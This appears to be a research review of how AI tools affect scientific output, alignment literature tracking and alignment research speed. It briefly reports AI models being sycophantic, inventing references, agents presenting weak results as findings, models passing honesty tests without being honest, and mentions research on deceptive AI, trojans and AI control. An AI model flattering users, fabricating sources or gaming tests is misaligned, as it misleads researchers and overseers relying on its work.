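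The increase was between 43% and 89%, depending on the site, for scientists with Asian names working in Asia, and between 24% and 46% for those with Caucasian names working in English-speaking countries. This difference suggests that much of the gain came from easier writing. Literature tools may have contributed, but the data cannot separate the effect of easier searching from that of easier writing.

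Adopters may also differ from other scientists in ways that the comparison misses. For example, someone may start using AI because they want to publish more. The method also registers adoption only when a scientist posts a paper. If someone finishes a long experiment and uses AI to write the first of three papers from it, they would be marked as an adopter just as their output was going to rise anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not established cause and effect. The detector also misses people who edit AI text heavily, and it cannot tell which co-author used AI.

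More papers don't necessarily mean a matching rise in useful research. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference, but among papers written with AI help, they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024 showed the same pattern. Polished writing used to be a rough sign of careful work, but readers can no longer use it to decide which AI-assisted papers to read. If every scientist posted 36% more papers and read no more than before, the average paper would have 27% fewer readers.

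Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise AI research from titles and abstracts. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts (F1 score 0.875). It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the methods predated the chatbot era. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

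The threefold difference is a poor guide to what AI would do for a typical scientist. People who publish a lot have more chances to be counted as AI users. Suppose one AI paper makes a scientist a user, and every paper has the same 0.75% chance of using AI. A scientist with ten papers would then have a 7% chance of being a user, and one with 100 papers would have a 53% chance. Users would look far more productive even if AI had no effect. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but those scientists could still differ in ambition, funding and access to data.

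A trial that gave AI to some scientists before others would be much more convincing. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) appeared to provide one, but in May 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research. The paper had reported that an AI tool greatly increased the number of new materials discovered at a company's laboratory, and many people cited it as evidence that AI was speeding up science. Literature summaries written before MIT's announcement may still repeat the result, so a reader who relies on one may not know that its best evidence has been withdrawn.

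### Whether AI narrows or widens research

AI search could strengthen the concentration that Chu and Evans describe. OpenScholar takes the most-cited results for some of its searches, and PaperQA2 uses citation counts to choose between references. If many researchers relied on such tools, they might all read the same famous papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite in an early case, after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing search in February 2023. They used records of 246 million arXiv views and downloads to compare visitors from Bing with visitors from Google, before and after the change. Visitors from Bing began to open books at a 26.3% higher rate, and the papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations. This is better evidence than simply comparing adopters with non-adopters, because Microsoft chose the date. But the chatbot may also have attracted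 new users to Bing who already had broader interests.

Scientists' own references changed in the same direction. After adopting AI, they were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the work they cited was about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations. These changes are small, and a wider range of references is useful only if the scientists citing them have read them. AI tools can supply real papers that scientists cite without opening, as well as invented ones. The data end in June 2024, before deep research agents became available.

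Hao and colleagues found that AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers in the same field. They turned each paper into an embedding, sampled both groups, and measured how widely each sample spread. The AI papers spread 4.63% less. Scientists who built on AI papers also engaged with one another 22% less. They also found that AI work gathers in areas with plenty of data, which could draw people away from important questions where data is scarce.

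That does not show that science as a whole has become narrower, because the comparison is between two groups of papers and the AI group is a tiny share of the total. Papers that share a method also tend to share vocabulary, such as "neural network", which would place their embeddings closer together even if their subjects were as varied as those of other papers. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI scores higher on two measures of novelty and on citations, with the size of the benefit depending on how scientists use AI. Individual AI papers could therefore be more original even if the group as a whole clustered around fewer subjects.

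The Bing result is more relevant to literature tools because it concerns how people search. It gives some reason to think that AI search need not confine a field to its best-known papers. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues describe is more of a warning about which projects people choose once AI makes some of them easy. Alignment research could narrow in a similar way if researchers favour questions with a ready-made benchmark over ones that nobody knows how to measure.

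### The growth of arXiv

Submissions to arXiv, where many alignment researchers post their work, are rising quickly. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

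One month's figures are not enough to judge the cap, since submissions might have risen even more without it. The cap also doesn't limit the many people who post only one or two papers a month. Some of the growth may reflect real progress, because AI has helped solve important problems as well as write thin papers.

Reading has not kept up with the number of new papers. Someone who reads 21 articles a month, the average in Tenopir and colleagues' survey, could read about one in 2,000 of October's submissions. Most of the rest would be outside their field, but the number within it has probably grown too. If a field's output doubles and its share of useful papers halves, a researcher has to screen twice as many papers to find the same number worth reading. A tool that doubles screening speed would then only keep screening time at its earlier level.

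## How do alignment researchers keep track of their literature?

Alignment researchers can't search most of their literature in a single database, as medical researchers can, because they publish on preprint servers, at conferences, on company websites and on forums. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety when they collected the field's papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They started from an existing collection and added papers by hand from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because the newest work often comes out as preprints and blog posts.

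The main forums are LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Posts there can contain original research, but they often lack a formal reference list, and academic databases rarely index them. A tool that follows citations will usually miss them.

### What searches miss

Even a careful search of academic databases can miss many relevant papers. For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), the reviewers checked the reference lists of the papers they had already found and identified 75 more, 44 of which they judged relevant. Those 44 made up a quarter of the 172 papers then under review, so the original search had found at most 74% of the relevant papers. The true share is probably lower, because the reviewers did not check the reference lists of the 44.

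Following references does not find everything either. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The review selected 112 studies by searching databases and following citations, then added seven papers that these methods had missed through a separate, targeted search. Several of the seven used older vocabulary, and some were outside the databases. All seven were influential or foundational works, which a newcomer would most need to read.

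The vocabulary also changes quickly. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is one writer's list of terms from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The writer made it to remember "what everything is".

### The size of the field

Counts of AI safety papers differ enormously because they define the field differently. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from its title and abstract. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on ten conferences, including some on language processing and ethics. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University trained a model to find safety articles across all of science. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO says it tried to capture "everything in the ballpark".

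| Count | Years | What counts as AI safety | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2019 to mid-2026 | Safety and misalignment of frontier models, leaving out ethics, truthfulness and general reliability | 2,328 |
| Silva and Oduro | 2020 to 2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, leaving out ethics and the reliability of narrow systems | 2,182 |
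| ETO | 2019 to 2024 | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | About 56,000 |

The last figure is an estimate based on ETO's page on AI safety, which lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the total. The same page shows how broad the definition is. The ten companies with the most articles include Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and appliances, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

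The best boundary depends on what the researcher needs. Someone who wants to keep up with alignment could use the papers in one of the narrow counts as a reading list. Someone who wants to know whether an experiment has already been done would have to search the broad literature too, because an engineer working on self-driving cars may have done it under another name.

All three counts show that the field is growing quickly. At the three machine learning conferences, the number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count had already reached 999 before the last of that year's conferences. Three-quarters of the papers since 2019 date from 2025 or 2026. At the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, the number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

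Academics in Tenopir and colleagues' survey read an average of about 250 articles a year. At that rate, a researcher in 2023 could have read every safety paper from the three main conferences and 150 other articles. In 2025, the same researcher could have read only a third of the safety papers from those conferences. Many of the alignment field's habits date from when researchers could keep up by reading everything.

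Following only the well-known safety groups has also become less useful. In 2019, five of the nine conference papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. These groups published far more than before, but most of the growth came from researchers outside them.

Conference papers are a poor guide to some topics, such as AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from an AI system that may be working against its developers. The three conferences had only nine papers on control in the whole period, while *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey that includes preprints and forum posts, lists 22 pieces of work on it from a single year. The real gap may be smaller, because each conference paper was counted under only one topic, and some control papers may have been counted under monitoring.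 Still, a researcher who searched only conference proceedings could easily conclude that hardly anyone worked on control.

### Whether researchers rediscover earlier work

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI researcher then at MIT, argued in a 12-part series on interpretability that the safety community kept reinventing or renaming earlier work. Most of its interpretability researchers worked in a few places, knew each other and shared ideas on the Alignment Forum. Casper had often heard them advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much. Yet when Casper and colleagues surveyed the wider field of interpretability, the safety community's work made up a significant part of only four of the survey's 21 subsections.

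One of Casper's examples is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which safety researchers call "polysemantic". Safety researchers often explain these neurons by "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so that the concepts overlap. Other machine learning researchers already used the term "entanglement" for cases where one part of a network mixed several factors, and had developed methods for separating them. Casper thought the new terms had confused people and cut safety researchers off from those methods.

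The concepts overlap, but entanglement describes the mixing, while superposition is a proposed reason for it. A safety researcher who knew the older term could have found methods to try and mistakes to avoid, but might still have needed a new word for the explanation. Someone who searched only for "polysemanticity" would have missed the older methods.

Another example is mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes as an attempt to fully specify a neural network's computations. Researchers might study a small network that adds numbers, guess its procedure, and test the guess. Casper pointed out that this amounts to finding a program that matches the network's behaviour. Computer scientists had worked for decades on program synthesis, which generates programs automatically, and others had already turned neural networks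 into decision trees and symbolic graphs. In Casper's view, safety researchers were doing by hand, on toy problems, work they would need to automate for real ones.

Readers of the series disputed this. One thought the link to program synthesis was possible but far from obvious, and said "reinventing" was much too strong a word. Another pointed out that interpretability researchers had written about a closer comparison, reverse engineering compiled programs. Casper replied that those writings drew analogies but did not provide methods.

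Casper also compared the search for deceptive AI with the search for trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and triggered by a particular cue. A reader objected that trojans cause a sharp change in behaviour, while a deceptive model may behave almost normally. Whether a model is deceptive depends partly on how it reasons. Tools for finding trojans may therefore help detect some kinds of deception but miss others.

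Safety researchers developed causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a network by swapping out the internal signals that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the network still behaves the same way. A reader pointed out that three academics, Geiger, Icard and Potts, had a closely related theory of causal abstraction, which compares how a network and a simpler model of it respond to such interventions. One of the developers of causal scrubbing replied that the team had known this work well and thought its own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it.

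The apparent rediscovery was therefore a missing reference. Still, anyone who followed the post's references would not have found the earlier theory. A peer reviewer might have asked for the citation before publication, but forum posts usually aren't peer reviewed.

Some readers defended rediscovery, arguing that working something out again can teach a researcher more than reading the answer, and that a new description can suggest new experiments. Others said that separate groups often use different names for the same idea, and that Casper needed to show a specific case of someone claiming an existing result as new.

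That criticism is fair, because Casper's examples mostly match broad concepts rather than particular experiments, though they are good evidence that safety researchers neglected related work. Nobody in the exchange estimated how many months of work an earlier search would have saved. The examples do show that a list pairing "polysemanticity" with "entanglement" would have been more useful than a faster search for either word. Making such a list requires knowledge of both fields.

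### How separate the field is

A citation study could test Casper's claim by checking how often safety researchers cite relevant work from outside their community. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* suggests similar future work. The two closest existing studies measure the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, but neither traces who cites whom.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within either the safety or the ethics community. They chose co-authorship because it shows direct collaboration, while citations are a noisier signal. However, researchers can read and cite each other's work for years without writing a paper together.

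Some of their other results suggest a less dramatic divide. In the network, 51% of authors had work that matched both safety and ethics keywords. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected through five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but this figure was still 52.9% with random labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, so it is weak evidence that the link between the fields is fragile.

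Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far 3,555 papers engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. Of the papers they could score, they classed 95.4% as disengaged. Many of these papers had no reason to discuss the other field. A paper on a faster way to train a reward model, for example, loses little by leaving out the ethics of facial recognition. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the two fields work in parallel, one can "rediscover" the other's ideas without citing them.

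There are also divisions within alignment. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022) grouped the field's articles into five clusters. One cluster, "alignment foundations", covers basic theory. It had few links to more applied work and came from comparatively few people. It appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, so a researcher who relied on arXiv would have missed most of it.

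### The Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018 as a doctoral student at Berkeley. It gave weekly summaries of new research along with Shah's opinions. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah describes it as a by-product of a "giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" and estimates that it took 300 to 400 hours in the first year, or about seven hours a week.

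Shah thought the newsletter was probably worth the time, but was unsure how much it helped technical safety researchers. It had 889 subscribers after a year, and just over half opened a typical issue. To make up for 350 hours of work, those 450 or so readers would each have had to save about 47 minutes a year, which seems easy. But many readers were students or people from other fields. If only 50 were researchers whose time Shah hoped to save, each would have had to save seven hours.

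*Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* gives later figures:

| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share opening an issue | Just over 50% | 39% |
| Share clicking a link | 10% to 15% | 4% |
| People opening an issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| People clicking a link | About 90 to 130 | About 100 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. The number of people reading the newsletter roughly doubled, while the number going on to the research hardly changed. The new readers may have wanted only an overview, or the summaries may have been good enough that people didn't need the papers, which would have saved them time. Click rates cannot separate these explanations.

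By May 2022 the newsletter had just over 2,600 subscribers, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page, and Shah was still writing most of it while working at DeepMind. A commenter on the first retrospective had suggested that editing it could become a full-time job, paid for by a grant or subscribers. The field had far fewer papers then. With the same effort per paper, covering 2025's conference papers would have taken many times as many hours as covering 2019's.

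People in alignment call this work distillation and the people who do it distillers. A good distillation can help a newcomer more than the original paper, but the distiller has no new result to publish, which makes the work hard to fund as research.

### The yearly shallow review

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the third in a yearly series from the consultancy Arb Research, with funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The reviewers went through arXiv papers on alignment, Alignment Forum posts and a year's worth of Twitter. They collected more than 2,000 links, kept about 700 and sorted them by research agenda. Each entry describes an agenda's aim and lists recent work.

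The reviewers call their review shallow because they are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. The roughly 80 entries took about 160 hours, not counting the time spent collecting and sorting the links. That is a modest amount of time if even a few research groups use the review to choose projects.

Unlike most literature reviews, this one records projects that have stopped and ideas that did not work out. Researchers seldom publish failures, so this may save more time than another list of successes. The review is also meant to help readers find the right person to ask. A team that learns an approach has failed can ask the people who tried it what went wrong.

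Two hours per entry leaves little time for checking. A reader familiar with the research company AE Studio reported that the entry on its work listed three outputs with correct links but invented titles. The entry also cited a nonexistent critique, at a web address that looked like a placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model was responsible, but the reviewers had written the text themselves and used models only for some of the processing.

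Publishing on a forum made it easy for the reader to report these errors, and the reviewers had promised to make corrections. They were also considering continuous updates instead of a yearly edition. This would suit a field that now produces hundreds of papers between editions, though someone would have to keep checking it all year.

### Machine-made maps

The 2022 study introduced the Alignment Research Dataset, an early attempt to collect the field's papers, forum posts and blogs in a form that software could search. According to their summary, the researchers were surprised to find that alignment publications on arXiv seemed to be falling. They suspected that their collection had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment research and used it to look for more. The apparent decline turned out to be a fault in the data.

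Someone who used the first version to choose a topic might have concluded that academic interest was fading. Its authors caught the error because the result contradicted what they knew about the field.

A later version, StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, draws on forums, personal blogs, arXiv and video channels. It holds between 10,000 and 100,000 entries, which anyone can download. But collecting the literature once is much easier than paying someone to keep it current, and by 2026 the public copy was out of date. One of its maintainers said they were the main bottleneck and had other projects to finish first.

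That admission came in the comments on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which describes a newer map from 2026. Its author, a former quantitative trader, had been learning about AI safety for about a month and couldn't find an easy way to search for relevant papers or datasets. The author built the map in four steps:

1. Claude searched for AI safety papers and existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers.
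2. The author collected every paper that cited at least three of these, about 8,000 in all.
3. Claude picked out the ones it was confident were about AI safety, about 3,000.
4. Claude read each one, summarised it, tagged its topics and recorded details such as the authors and year.

The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers. Academics reported to Tenopir and colleagues that they spend 32 minutes per article, and at that rate a person would need about 2,100 hours, more than a working year, to read them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read about 30% of the papers, and the author switched to the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 for the rest after realising how many there would be.

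The map's summaries are meant to be short enough for an AI model to read them all and choose the papers worth reading for a particular problem. The author used the map to find datasets, including some from little-known papers, for a project on removing political bias from a Chinese model. This benefit is plausible, since a dataset often gets only a few lines in a paper. But the only evidence is the author's own experience, with no comparison to an ordinary search.

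The author also concluded that most of the papers did little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and blamed academic incentives to publish. Many people in the field share this worry, but a month of study and AI summaries are a weak basis for judging thousands of papers. Claude had also scored each paper for novelty and usefulness, but the author advised readers not to put much weight on those scores.

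The author acknowledged other weaknesses in the map. The choice of the first 350 papers affects everything that follows, coverage of 2020 and 2021 is thin, and the method misses most work that isn't on arXiv. Readers soon noticed that the map lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, the website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, and had nothing from Distill, an online journal that published several of the field's best-known early papers.

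One reader, a former member of the Anthropic team, at first thought more papers were missing from the database. The papers were there, but the reader had overlooked them because their arXiv versions had almost no citations. Researchers probably cite the versions on the team's website instead. Tools that rank papers by citations could therefore put some of the most influential interpretability work near the bottom of the list.

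Several readers asked for forum posts to be added to the map. The author had not found a systematic way to choose them, and began adapting the code behind the Alignment Research Dataset for this purpose. Forum posts would fill the largest gap in the map's coverage of the safety community, but would do little about the problem Casper described. The map grows by adding papers that cite earlier safety papers, so it would never add a study of entanglement written before the safety community took up the subject, because that study could not have cited them.

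## Have AI research assistants sped up alignment research?

The non-profit Ought first built Elicit, partly because software that did some of the searching and reading might help alignment researchers make progress sooner. Elicit is now a general commercial service, and people working to make AI more powerful can use it just as easily. Its value to alignment therefore depends on how much it speeds up alignment researchers and how much it speeds up everyone else.

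### Why theorists got less help than programmers

In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), the alignment theorist Abram Demski argued that language models helped programmers far more than they helped theorists. Demski works on mathematical philosophy, which tries to turn loose ideas into precise definitions and axioms. The models often wrote bad code, which Demski could get working by repeatedly pointing out the faults, but they produced "garbage" when the conversation turned to alignment theory.

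This was puzzling, because both jobs involve turning an idea in ordinary language into something formal. The models had probably seen much less mathematical philosophy than code in training, but Demski was unsure how much this mattered. The philosophy may also be harder, though Demski thought this was only part of the explanation.

The models were also sycophantic. They enthusiastically agreed with whatever Demski proposed and summarised it back without adding insights or useful criticism, which is a serious fault when a researcher needs to know where an argument fails. When Demski asked for references on a very niche topic, the models usually made them up.

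Feedback probably matters too. A user soon notices a faulty program because it crashes or fails a test, but can miss a faulty definition for months.

Demski reported no systematic experiment and acknowledged another possible explanation. Language models tend to help beginners more than experts, and Demski might be a worse programmer than theorist. If so, newcomers to alignment would get more out of the models than Demski did. One reader added that many safety researchers spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning and mathematics, where the complaint might not apply.

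### What theorists reported in 2026

Some of these problems have eased. AI tools that can search now rarely invent references, and models have solved some of Erdős's problems themselves. But those problems were already precisely stated, and alignment theorists often have to work out how to state theirs.

A 2026 forum thread, *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, gives a more recent account. Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that tries to define things like agency and optimisation mathematically. A researcher who works with the theorist David Lorell replied that Lorell tried to hand something to a language model at least once a day on average. The researcher said the models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact relevant to the problem. They occasionally combined a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually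 simple proof, but they were almost always useless for anything novel.

By contrast, within a few months Claude Code had gone from helping the pair's coding a little to speeding it up dramatically. It could quickly write simple tests of an idea, although the researcher thought it had mediocre taste.

The gap that Demski described had probably widened for these two people. But the thread is only one team's account, and the pair were still testing two newer models, Fable and Sol, which they already considered better at the things earlier models did fairly well.

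"Google Search Plus Plus" describes help with the literature, so this was the main help these theorists got from AI outside coding. It could be very useful, because a theorist who defines a new quantity may not know that statisticians studied it decades ago under another name. A model trained on both fields' papers may make the connection from a description. The researcher did not estimate how much time this saved.

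### AI systems that do alignment research

An AI system that did a whole alignment project would also do the literature work. So far, how well AI systems do on these projects depends heavily on whether there is a score for them to improve.

One project with a score is weak-to-strong training, which is a small-scale version of a central alignment problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. To imitate this, researchers train a strong model on answers from a weaker one, and measure how much of the gap between the two they can recover:

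share recovered = (trained model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 70% when trained on the weak model's answers, the method has recovered half the gap.

In 2026, Wen and colleagues had a group of AI agents work in parallel on improving this score, and the agents did better than two human researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the two researchers recovered 23% in a week. This is a real alignment question, and the agents' success suggests that AI can speed up at least this kind of work. But people had already chosen the question and the score, and two researchers working for a week show little of what a whole field could do.

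*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research questions that have no score. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference, one about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

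| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both authors clearly rejected the agents' work. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas closely resembled the original authors' ideas. However, the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

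They also engaged only shallowly with the literature, and the reviewers thought the papers were not well justified against earlier work. Both agents could have read much more, since they used less than half of their model budget and finished with hours to spare, but an agent that can search the whole web still has to recognise when it needs to.

The AI systems were better at reviewing research than at doing it. The agents had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, whereas a person could have changed the experiment. An AI reviewer may therefore help a human researcher even if an AI researcher would make poor use of its advice.

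The test covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models have since replaced the two used, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with some of the newer ones.

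Checking earlier work, by contrast, often has a clear measure of success. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark 15 months later. An alignment researcher deciding whether to build on an experiment could therefore have an AI tool rerun it first, if the original team had released its code and data. Rerunning the experiment wouldn't show whether it measured the right thing.

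### Anthropic's estimates of its own speed-up

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains the approach, in which Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work AI systems had led. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company will publish its measures regularly. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from within the company.

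The 26% covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so it is not an estimate for alignment or literature work. It is also not a speed-up. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work, and that work no longer needed any human time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. Time spent supervising Claude would reduce this, while faster work on the other 74% would increase it. The speed-up would also be smaller if Claude was leading tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

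Staff estimates are much higher. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about 12 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, shows how this estimate could fit with METR's estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

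The argument has three steps. First, AI systems improve through more computing power as well as better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and AI speeds up only the methods, these must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Second, finding better methods takes experiments as well as people's time. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight:

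speed-up in finding methods = √(speed-up in researchers' labour)

A two- to threefold gain in methods therefore requires a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Third, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so they need more help to keep up the pace. Cotra arrives at a labour speed-up of perhaps tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

Other estimates of the labour speed-up needed to double progress differ a lot. Anthropic had put it at roughly ten times the speed-up it observed at the time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a speed-up of about 40 times, but disputes that figure and guesses about five times. If staff reports of a fourfold gain are right, AI had nearly doubled the company's progress by Redwood's estimate but barely changed it by Anthropic's.

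Those reports are also unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how staff used the company's models, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR's earlier trial of software developers also found that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

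Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers being able to think, read, speak and type ten times faster. Suppose a researcher used to spend a fifth of their time on literature. If that part still took as long as before, the total speed-up could not exceed fivefold, even if everything else took no time. To reach tenfold, literature work would have to become at least twice as fast, or the researcher would have to do less of it. So if the staff estimates are right, Anthropic's researchers have changed how they read, but the estimates do not show whether they read more efficiently or now skip some of what they used to read.

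Counts of code are similarly ambiguous. One reader, discussing a model by METR researcher Kwa, considered a team that spends half its time coding. If every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work, the team could finish only twice as many projects even if coding took no time, so it would need only twice as much code. If its code output more than doubles, either the other work has become faster or each project now contains more code.

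Better data may have to come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that the available evidence is not enough to measure how far AI has automated AI research. Most of the useful information comes from what companies choose to release.

### How large a trial would have to be

None of these results isolates the effect of help with the literature on alignment research. Wen and colleagues' agents were working to improve a score, Kirgis and colleagues tested whole projects, and Anthropic's figures combine many kinds of work. The theorists' account comes closest, but nobody measured how long their work took.

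A trial that timed whole projects would need to be very large. In the earlier example of a 100-day project, a literature tool made the work only 1.11 times faster, after counting the time spent checking its output. The length of alignment projects varies much more than that for other reasons. Suppose about two-thirds of them take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical length. By the standard formula for sample sizes, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up of 1.11 would then need about 360 projects in each group, or 720 in total. Three leading machine learning conferences accepted only slightly more safety papers than that in 2025 (744).

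Timing only the literature work would be much easier. In the same example, that work takes half as long with the tool, including checking. If these tasks vary as much as projects do, about ten tasks in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A research group could run that trial in a few months. The group would still have to check that the faster searches were as good, and it would not learn whether the tool led people to choose better projects.

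### Whether safety or capability research gains more

The same tools also help capability research, which tries to make AI systems more powerful. Demski's essay begins with a short story by Gabriel Mukobi in which language models speed up capability research much more than safety research, and things go badly. Demski thought the real situation was already disturbingly close to this.

An invented example shows why relative speed matters. Suppose AI systems will become dangerous after ten more years of capability research at the old pace, and the safety work needed to control them will take 12 years. Safety research will then be two years late. If capability research doubles in speed, the systems become dangerous in five years, and safety research must become 2.4 times faster to finish in time. If both double in speed, safety research is one year late instead of two, but governments have only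 half as long to prepare.

There is evidence that capability research has sped up. Anthropic's early warning threshold is met when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed this threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the company's acceleration falls from about 2x to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from other companies. The estimate also measures only how fast models improve at well-defined tasks, and progress in alignment may not have kept up.

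*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives a reason to think AI research assistants have not sped up alignment research. It describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Much capability research aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score or the cost of training. Some alignment problems are like this, including weak-to-strong training, but a good score on an honesty test may only mean that the model has learned to pass the test. If AI helps most where success is easy to check, it should speed up capability research more than alignment research.

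However, capability research also has open-ended parts. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two questions about AI research in general, and the agents' failures would slow capability projects too. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, so the gap between the two kinds of task could narrow even if it has grown until now.

Computing power could also favour alignment. In Cotra's model, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the speed of finding better methods, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. Work that depends less on large experiments would gain more from the same help. If labour has a weight of w, and the available computing power stays the same:

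speed-up in research = (speed-up in labour)^w

In this table, the weight of 0.5 comes from Cotra's model and the other inputs are invented.

| Type of research | Speed-up in labour | Weight of labour | Speed-up in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Alignment experiments on small models | 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Alignment theory | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

Alignment experiments could therefore gain more than capability research, while theory falls further behind. This fits the theorists' report that AI greatly sped up their coding but did little for new theory. The lag in theory would be bad news if the hardest alignment problems are theoretical. Researchers disagree about whether they are, which probably explains some of the disagreement over whether AI is helping safety enough.

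### Building tools for safety work

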